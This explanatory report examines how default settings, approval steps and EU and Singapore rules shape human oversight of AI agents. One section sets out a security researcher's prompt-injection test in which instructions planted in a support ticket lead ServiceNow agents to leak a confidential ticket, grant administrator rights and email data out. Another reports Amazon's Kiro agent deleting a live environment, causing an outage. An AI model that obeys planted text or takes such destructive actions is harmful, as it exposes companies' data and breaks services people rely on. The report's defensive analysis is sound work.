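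The two studies differ on how limits change over time. Pan and colleagues found that experimental systems could run for more steps than deployed ones, which suggests that teams tighten limits before real users arrive. Claude Code's users loosened their limits as they became familiar with it. Both could be true, since a company that puts an agent to work risks its customers' money and trust, while a programmer can throw away bad code. But Pan and colleagues compared different systems at different stages and didn't follow any one agent from prototype to production.

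Both data sets are also old for this field. The interviewees were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, then the best available. Pan and colleagues are working on direct audits of deployed systems, which could show whether the approval steps builders describe exist. Anthropic's newer figures, from August, point to more autonomy in Claude Code, but they don't include a new estimate for the agents its customers build. For those agents, the 73% from early 2026 remains Anthropic's main published figure, and it excludes Bedrock and other developers' models.

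## ServiceNow and Amazon's Kiro: two failures traced to settings

Surveys and samples of tool calls show how often people take part in an agent's work, but rarely which setting mattered when an agent did harm. Two cases from late 2025 give more detail. A security researcher tricked ServiceNow's agents into leaking data in a test, and Amazon's coding agent Kiro reportedly deleted part of a live AWS service. Both cases led to a dispute about whose setting was at fault.

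### How one ServiceNow agent finds another

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run IT help desks and other internal services. Its agents can read support tickets, change records and send email. They were formerly part of a product called Now Assist and are now part of ServiceNow Otto. They can also pass work to one another. When an agent can't finish a task, a component called the Orchestrator looks for another that can.

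In November 2025 AppOmni, which sells security monitoring for business software, published research on this feature by Aaron Costello, then its head of security research. He found that one agent could call another only under three conditions, all of which ServiceNow's defaults met:

- **The model supports discovery.** Customers could choose between two models for their conversational agents, and both supported it.
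- **The agents are on the same team.** ServiceNow automatically grouped agents that a company deployed to the same chat assistant.
- **The agent is discoverable.** ServiceNow made each agent discoverable when someone published it.

Because of these defaults, an agent might be able to do far more than its list of tools showed. Suppose the shop had one agent that only sorted complaints and another that paid refunds. If both worked in the same assistant, the sorting agent could ask the other to pay a refund, even though it had no refund tool itself. According to AppOmni, most users and even administrators don't know that the components behind these handovers exist. AppOmni gives no figures, but if it is right, administrators can't be relied on to review these settings.

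### The test

Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents where only an administrator could use them. One summarises and categorises support tickets, and the other can read, create and update records. He also set up an ordinary user account that could create tickets but couldn't read other people's. He used that account to write a ticket containing instructions for any agent that read it.

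When the administrator had an agent process the ticket, the agents followed the planted instructions and copied confidential text from another ticket to a place where the ordinary user could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and to email data out of the system.

The ordinary user never had permission to open the confidential ticket, but ServiceNow's agents run by default with the permissions of whoever starts them, in this case an administrator. This default is often safer than Copilot Studio's older rule for unattended agents, which gives an agent its maker's access. It still offers little protection when a user with broad permissions asks an agent to read text that a stranger wrote.

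### What supervised mode changes

Each tool on a ServiceNow agent has an execution mode. According to ServiceNow's *Add a record operation to an AI agent*, a supervised tool needs input from a person while the agent is running, and an autonomous tool doesn't. AppOmni reports that the attacks succeed only when tools run autonomously and recommends supervised mode for any tool that can change records or send email.

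In Costello's test, supervised mode would have given the administrator a chance to stop the copying. The administrator had asked for help with one ticket, so a request to copy text from another should have looked odd. Such a request is probably easier to notice than one bad refund among hundreds, although most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. Like other approval steps, supervision is less practical for agents that run unattended.

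Each tool's maker sets it to run supervised or autonomously. ServiceNow also lists a system property, off by default, that makes tools run autonomously even if their makers chose supervision. The list has no property that makes every tool supervised, so an administrator can apparently remove supervision from all tools at once but has to add it to each tool separately.

ServiceNow's *AiAgent* gives "copilot" as the default mode for agents that programmers define in code. This presumably means supervised, since the alternative is "autopilot". But ServiceNow's complete example sets all three tools to "autopilot", including one that saves records to a database. A programmer who copies the example loses the more cautious default, as with OpenAI's sample code for approvals.

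ServiceNow offered all the settings that mattered in the test, and nobody had locked any of them to a safer value:

| Setting | ServiceNow's preset at the time | Who could choose otherwise | Value in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One that supports discovery | Administrator | One that supports discovery |
| Team | Agents in the same assistant share a team | Administrator | The preset |
| Discoverability | On when someone publishes the agent | Administrator | The preset |
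| Credentials | Those of the person who starts the agent | Maker | The administrator's |
| Approval | Unclear for the ready-made agents | Maker | Autonomous |

Costello set up the test himself, acting as administrator, maker and attacker. AppOmni doesn't say whether ServiceNow supplied the ready-made tools in autonomous mode or Costello turned that mode on. If he turned it on, the leak required a risky choice as well as risky defaults.

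### ServiceNow's reply and later changes

ServiceNow's security team told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended and updated the documentation to make this clearer. Costello agreed, telling The Hacker News (2025) that "it's expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". He added that these settings are easy to overlook.

Both sides therefore agreed about how the software worked. ServiceNow's reply explains why it didn't treat the finding as a bug, but a feature can work as designed and still have an unsafe default. ServiceNow had a reason to let agents find each other, since this saves customers from planning every handover. AppOmni had a commercial reason to emphasise the danger, because its article promotes a product that monitors agents, but Costello's test gives enough detail to show that the danger was real.

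ServiceNow later tightened several related settings. Since December 2025, makers have had to specify which of a user's roles an agent may use, according to Chen, a ServiceNow employee. If the maker leaves out the administrator role, an agent started by an administrator should no longer be able to give someone else administrator rights. It might still copy a confidential ticket, because an agent that manages tickets needs permission to read and update them.

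This protection also depends on a system property. ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents* warns that if the property isn't on, agents inherit all the roles of the person who starts them.

In 2026 ServiceNow changed the default for who can start an agent. New installations deny access to any agent without its own access rule, whereas earlier versions allowed it. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* explains that companies upgrading from an older version get the new default only if their administrators opt in. The companies that have used agents longest may therefore still have the looser setting.

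The new default wouldn't have stopped Costello's attack, because the administrator was allowed to start the agents. But it does show that ServiceNow changed its mind about a similar setting. In *Deny-by-default ACL configuration*, ServiceNow acknowledges that allowing access by default had been "expanding the platform attack surface".

The defaults that let agents find each other may not have changed. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI Agents release notes* for its 2026 Australia version list the new access default but no change to automatic teams or discoverability. An administrator must now select which assistants can call an agent, according to *Select channels and status for an AI agent*. *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer* describes a switch for discoverability but doesn't give its default, so a company would need to check the setting on its own agents.

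ServiceNow also added a "kill switch" for agents that the same records trigger repeatedly. According to the release notes, it automatically disables such an agent, but its default is "warn_only", so an administrator has to change that setting before it stops anything. By default, it also looks for repeated runs involving at least 25 records, so an attack that needs only one ticket wouldn't trigger it.

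### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

On 20 February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused an interruption at AWS two months earlier. According to The Decoder's summary, four people familiar with the matter said engineers had allowed Kiro to change a system that customers use. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the software was running, and a 13-hour interruption followed.

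Amazon published a reply the next day, describing an "extremely limited event" that affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 geographic regions. It attributed the event to "user error", not AI, saying someone had misconfigured a role, which is a set of permissions for a person or program. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or with a person making the change by hand. It said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption.

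Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Employees had linked a second AWS incident to another Amazon coding tool, Amazon Q Developer, but Amazon denied that this incident happened.

The anonymous employees said that Kiro chose to delete the environment in December. Amazon neither denied this nor mentioned the deletion in its reply, which explained why the agent was able to do it. Both accounts could therefore be accurate.

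Two checks should have required human approval before Kiro changed the live system. Amazon says that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. Its changes normally need sign-off from two people, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*. But Kiro was using its operator's permissions, which were broader than they should have been.

A senior AWS employee said the engineers had let the agent work without intervening. If so, they had probably turned off Kiro's requests for approval or approved its actions in advance. Alternatively, someone may have approved the deletion without understanding its effect. Amazon didn't explain in its reply which of these happened, so it is unclear whether the approval step was missing or had failed.

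| Setting | Who offered and preset it | Who could lock it | What happened in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro's requests for permission | Kiro's makers, with requests on | Unreported | Engineers reportedly let Kiro work without intervening |
| Credentials | Kiro's makers, who let it use its operator's permissions | AWS, through its access rules | The operator's role allowed too much |
| Sign-off by two people | AWS, as its normal rule | AWS | The extra access apparently let Kiro avoid it |
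| Peer review for access to live systems | AWS | AWS, which made it mandatory afterwards | Not yet mandatory |

Amazon responded with "numerous safeguards" and named one of them, mandatory peer review for access to live systems. This protects better than telling engineers to be careful, because one person can no longer grant that access without a colleague's review. A rule outside the agent, of the kind AWS now sells to customers, could also have blocked the deletion.

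### Why both explanations can be true

"User error" means that someone chose a bad setting or failed to correct one. "Unsafe default" means that the initial setting provided by a product or company made harm likely. One event can involve both, for example when someone keeps a default that doesn't suit the system.

In the ServiceNow test, a company that left powerful tools on autonomous would have made an error, and ServiceNow's defaults would have made it much more dangerous by connecting those tools to other agents. Even if each customer was responsible for its own settings, ServiceNow had more power to prevent the problem, because it could change the defaults for every new customer, while a customer could correct only its own installation. Microsoft's list of ten common misconfigurations raises the same issue, since Microsoft presets many of the settings that makers get wrong.

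The Kiro case is less clearly a failure of default settings. Kiro's preset was cautious, and the documented mistake was in the permissions someone at AWS had given the operator. The case is better described as an individual error that controls should have caught but didn't. Amazon's decision to make peer review mandatory suggests that it also saw a weakness in its process, although the company says it learns from all incidents, even those with small effects.

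The "user" was an Amazon employee. Amazon also built Kiro, ran the damaged service and set the rules for access to it, so blaming the user still leaves responsibility with the company. If the same thing happened to a business that had bought Kiro, blaming the user would shift responsibility from Amazon to its customer.

Amazon came close to accepting both explanations in a later dispute about its retail website. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reported four serious incidents in one week and linked the site's failures to inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an old wiki. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that AI wasn't the cause. It said its systems had allowed a user error to have "broader impact than it should have".

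That reply may still understate AI's role. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the incidents. The deletion doesn't prove that AI caused the failures, because the early draft may have been wrong.

### Whether a different model would have stopped

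In both cases, the settings allowed the harm, and different settings would probably have prevented it without any change to the model. In the ServiceNow case, a supervised tool would have waited for the administrator's approval, whatever the planted text said. A narrower role would have blocked Kiro from deleting the environment, however strongly the model favored that solution.

The two cases can't show how often such failures happen. Costello proved that a dangerous combination of settings was possible, but he didn't count the companies that had it. The Kiro interruption became news because something broke, and an agent that has excessive permissions but never misuses them is unlikely to be reported.

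The models also contributed to both failures. A model that treated the ticket's text only as information might have ignored the instructions planted in it, and a more cautious coding agent might have asked before deleting a live environment. ServiceNow now lets customers use models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so a researcher could repeat Costello's test on each with the same settings. If one model refused nine times out of ten, that would show that training matters, but an attacker could still keep opening tickets until one attempt worked.

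## The EU AI Act: who must provide for human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns in advance part of the responsibility that ServiceNow and Amazon argued about after something had gone wrong. For uses the law classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, one party must design the AI system so that people can oversee it, and another must appoint those people. When a business builds its own agent on someone else's platform, it can be hard to tell which party has which duty.

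### Three roles and at least four parties

The provider of a general-purpose model puts a model such as Claude or Gemini on the market. The provider of an AI system develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or starts using it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. One company can have several of these roles. Anthropic is a model provider when it sells access to Claude and a system provider when it sells Claude Code.

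| Party | Likely role | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Also a system provider if it sells a finished agent |
| Cloud host | Supplier to whoever provides the system | The host and the developer may both count as suppliers of the model |
| Agent builder | Provider of an AI system | Its product may be only a set of tools until a customer builds an agent |
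| Deploying company | Deployer | Can become the provider by building an agent for a high-risk use |

CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that real supply chains are often far more complex than the law's fixed roles. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) proposes finer roles, separating companies that fine-tune a model from those that integrate it into a product. Salesforce would be an integrator when it runs another company's model inside Agentforce.

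Cloud hosts fit the Act's roles least well. On Bedrock, AWS controls the service that runs Claude, while Anthropic knows how it trained and tested the model. A customer that needed information about both the service and the model might have to ask both companies.

The law also treats the deploying company as a single party and doesn't distinguish employees who build agents from administrators. A recruiter who builds a screening agent could therefore give the whole company a provider's duties.

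### What each party must do

Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

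The measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and setting. Article 14 doesn't generally require approval before each action, so it doesn't fix a level on Feng and colleagues' scale. An L4 agent could comply if its approval step covered the decisions that matter. An L5 agent that sent rejections by itself would be harder to defend, because nobody could reverse a decision before the applicant received it. EU data protection law separately restricts decisions about people that software makes alone.

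Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and tell people when the system is used to make decisions about them. Like Anthropic's contractual rule on hiring, Article 26 sets no limit on how many applications one reviewer may handle, though a reviewer who must check a thousand a day arguably lacks the necessary support.

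Model developers have a narrower duty under Article 53. They must give companies that build systems on their models enough information to understand what the models can and can't do, but they don't have to add an approval step to a customer's agent or find out whether it has one. A company that only deploys a system has to rely mainly on the system provider's instructions.

None of these duties would require anyone to approve a refund. The law lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education and policing, and refunds aren't among them. The shop does have to support its staff's understanding of AI, but under the 2026 amendments it needn't guarantee any particular level of understanding.

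### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed most of the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It came into force on 27 July, days before those rules were due to apply. Article 53 is in the chapter on general-purpose models, which has applied since August 2025, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

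| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Article 53 on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Articles 14, 25 and 26 for listed uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

If a company starts using a high-risk system before the relevant date, the rules apply only once someone significantly changes the system's design. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An employer that starts using a screening agent in November 2027 might therefore avoid the new duties at first.

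The exemption could be short-lived for an agent. Its maker may change its tools or instructions every few weeks, and the model's developer may withdraw the version the agent uses. The amendments don't specify whether replacing the model counts as a significant change.

### A recruiter builds a screening agent

Suppose a recruiter uses a general agent builder to make an agent that starts whenever an application arrives. It reads the CV, scores the applicant and adds the score to a ranked list. In the morning, the recruiter interviews the people at the top.

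This is almost certainly a high-risk use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include a very similar tool among their examples. Recruiters in that example can override the rankings, but the tool is still high-risk because its scores are a main basis for their decisions. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

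Adding an approval step wouldn't change the system's high-risk classification. The European Commission explains that human involvement doesn't alter a system's purpose, and that high-risk systems must have human oversight. Systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, such as converting CVs to a standard format, can be exempt, but not if they profile people. The employer also couldn't avoid the rules by using separate agents to read the CVs, score them and compile the list, because the Commission would treat linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system.

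It is less clear who provides the system. If the platform's documents consistently exclude hiring, Article 25 makes the employer the provider, because the employer has changed the purpose of a general product to a high-risk one. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a legal commentary from Data Protection Report, lists creating an agent to sift CVs among the ways a company can become a provider. The employer would then need to manage the system's risks, write technical documentation, assess whether the system complies with the law, and register it before the agent processed any applications.

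The platform company may already be the provider if it advertises its product as suitable for almost anything. Under the Commission's draft, a general product is high-risk if its documents don't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding hiring in the terms of service isn't enough if the company's examples or marketing promote that use. The employer would then normally be only a deployer, unless it put its own name on the system or substantially modified it.

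A platform company could also argue that it sells tools and that the recruiter used them to create a new system. Under that argument, the employer would again be the provider. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the question. Until then, an employer would be wise to assume that it is the provider.

| Duty | If the platform excludes hiring | If the platform allows almost any use |
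|---|---|---|
| Act as provider | The employer | Probably the platform company |
| Make it possible to override and stop the agent | The employer | Probably the platform company |
| Appoint a competent person to oversee it | The employer | The employer |
| Tell applicants about the AI | The employer | The employer |

The employer must appoint the overseer in both cases. If the employer is also the provider, it must also make intervention possible on a platform that another company designed. It can require approval before the agent rejects anyone only if the platform offers an approval step or lets the employer build one. The law may therefore give this second duty to the company that chooses a setting, even though another company decides whether the setting exists.

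### Help from the platform company

When a customer becomes the provider, Article 25 normally requires the original provider to help. Under the amended version, this includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known failures and giving access for testing. But the original provider doesn't have to do any of this if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. So if an employer became the provider because the platform excluded hiring, that exclusion could also remove the employer's right to the platform's help.

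Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. The 2026 amendments explicitly added AI models to the supplies this covers and made breaches of both duties subject to fines. The rule on suppliers exempts many open-source tools but not companies that exclude high-risk uses, so it is unclear whether a platform that prohibits use in hiring would still have to help the provider.

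These rules give platform companies a reason to state clearly which uses they support. Microsoft, for example, promotes Copilot Studio with the story of an HR specialist who automates onboarding. The Commission's draft counts onboarding as recruitment if it can still affect whether someone gets the job, as a background check on a provisional hire might. Setting up an email account after hiring has ended would not count.

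Data Protection Report advises companies to use policies and, ideally, technical controls to avoid becoming providers by accident. In Copilot Studio, an administrator could use the data security settings to leave the recruitment system off the list of approved connectors. That would be more reliable than expecting every maker to know the law.

The choice of model can also change who supervises a platform company. The EU's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, while national authorities generally supervise the rest. If Google counted as the provider of a hiring agent, the AI Office would normally supervise Google when the agent ran on Gemini, and a national authority would do so when it ran on Claude. In both cases, a national authority would supervise the employer as a deployer.

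### Singapore starts with the deploying organisation

Singapore's 2026 framework for agentic AI avoids much of this difficulty. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) describes it as a practical guide for businesses that makes the organisations deploying agents accountable. The framework calls for meaningful human control throughout an agent's life and a clear division of responsibilities inside and outside the organisation. It also covers technical controls and users' responsibilities.

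Under this framework, the employer would be accountable for its screening agent whether or not the platform's marketing mentioned hiring. The shop would also be accountable for its refund agent, because the framework addresses businesses that deploy agents in general. The EU's law offers stronger remedies for the uses it covers, since the framework is a guide and doesn't bring the same fines or legal duties.

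Singapore's approach also depends more on what the deploying organisation can do. Staufer and colleagues found that enterprise platforms leave many guardrails for customers to add. A clear division of responsibilities with the platform company would help, but a small business has little power to negotiate one.

### Wang's case for the deploying company

Wang uses the Singapore framework to argue more broadly that, when an agent is about to take an important action, the final decision should belong to the organisation that authorises the action and bears its legal, operational and commercial consequences. Wang says developers should still decide whether to release a dangerous capability, because they see evidence of the danger first. If an action raises both kinds of concern, Wang wants controls at both levels.

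The argument depends mainly on what each party knows. Suppose an agent is about to send a confidential file to an outside law firm. The model's developer may recognise that the file is sensitive, but it doesn't know whether the company has approved that firm or whether the address is a personal one. The developer may also see a command to change a live system without knowing which other services depend on that system.

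This is convincing for most of the settings that determine an agent's autonomy. The shop knows its customers, its usual refund amounts and which employee can approve an exception. A developer that set one refund limit for every business would get it wrong for most of them.

Wang also cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology executives were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control. The survey supports the claim that responsibility and control are often separated, but it doesn't show that deploying companies should have more control. Making platform companies and developers more accountable would also reduce that separation.

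Wang compares the two positions on six criteria and favors the deploying company on five. Two of those five are whether governance works across different platforms and whether it leaves a lasting record of each action. These are also the main benefits of Wang's own governance method, Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, which gives each action a certificate recording its approval and outcome. He acknowledges that his closeness to the method could bias the comparison.

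The opposing position may also be less extreme than the comparison suggests. Wang's main example is Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants authorities to be able to block the release of unsafe models. That is compatible with letting a shop decide its own refunds. But Anthropic also requires human review of hiring recommendations, a decision that Wang's division would presumably leave to the employer.

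### People who bear the consequences without deciding

The argument has a weakness when an applicant is wrongly rejected. If the screening agent gives a good candidate a low score because of a career gap, the candidate loses the chance of a job. The employer may hire someone else who does the work well and never learn of the mistake. Taken literally, a rule that gave authority to whoever bears the consequences would give some of it to the applicant.

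Wang discusses five objections, but none concerns harm to people outside the deploying company. He might answer that an employer faces legal consequences if it treats applicants unfairly, but this is true only to the extent that the law creates those consequences and someone detects the unfairness. The AI Act partly meets these conditions by requiring oversight and making employers tell applicants about the AI. Wang's principle therefore works better alongside such a law than as a replacement for one.

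The same problem can arise outside the high-risk list. A refund agent that wrongly refuses customers saves the shop money, at least until they complain or shop elsewhere, so the shop has a much stronger reason to catch overpayments than wrongful refusals. If the shop alone chose the approval rule, it might send large refunds to a manager and let the agent refuse claims without review. Anthropic's rule for insurers protects outsiders from that kind of choice by requiring review of refusals but not of full payments.

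*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for Australia's government, describes failures that occur when agents from different organisations interact. Each company might have approved its own agent's actions, but no single company could correct the combined result. The report concludes that some of these risks need shared rules or public infrastructure. Wang's choice between developer and deployer doesn't provide either.

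### Deciding without seeing inside the model

Customers also can't inspect the models they are supposed to control. A developer may know from its own tests that a model becomes unreliable when it reads long documents, but an employer using the model to read CVs may not. Wang accepts this problem but argues that developers should address it through better disclosure, not by making the final decision themselves.

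Disclosure would help, and Articles 25 and 53 require some of it. But a developer can disclose only the failures it has found. Wang also reports that an index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40 in 2025. He treats the fall as a reason not to give developers more authority, but it also leaves deploying companies less informed when they exercise their own authority.

An employer can still learn a lot without seeing inside the model, for example by running the agent on old applications and checking whether it scores some groups lower for no good reason. The 2026 amendments let deployers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only under strict conditions and where other data wouldn't be enough. An employer with a few dozen applicants a year would struggle to detect anything but the largest differences between groups.

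Suppose many employers build screening agents on the same model, and it slightly underrates people who have changed careers. Each employer might see nothing unusual, even as many of them reject the same applicants. The model's developer could look for this pattern by testing the model on thousands of invented CVs, even if it never saw a real application. Employers would need the developer's results to know there was a problem, and each could then decide how to respond.
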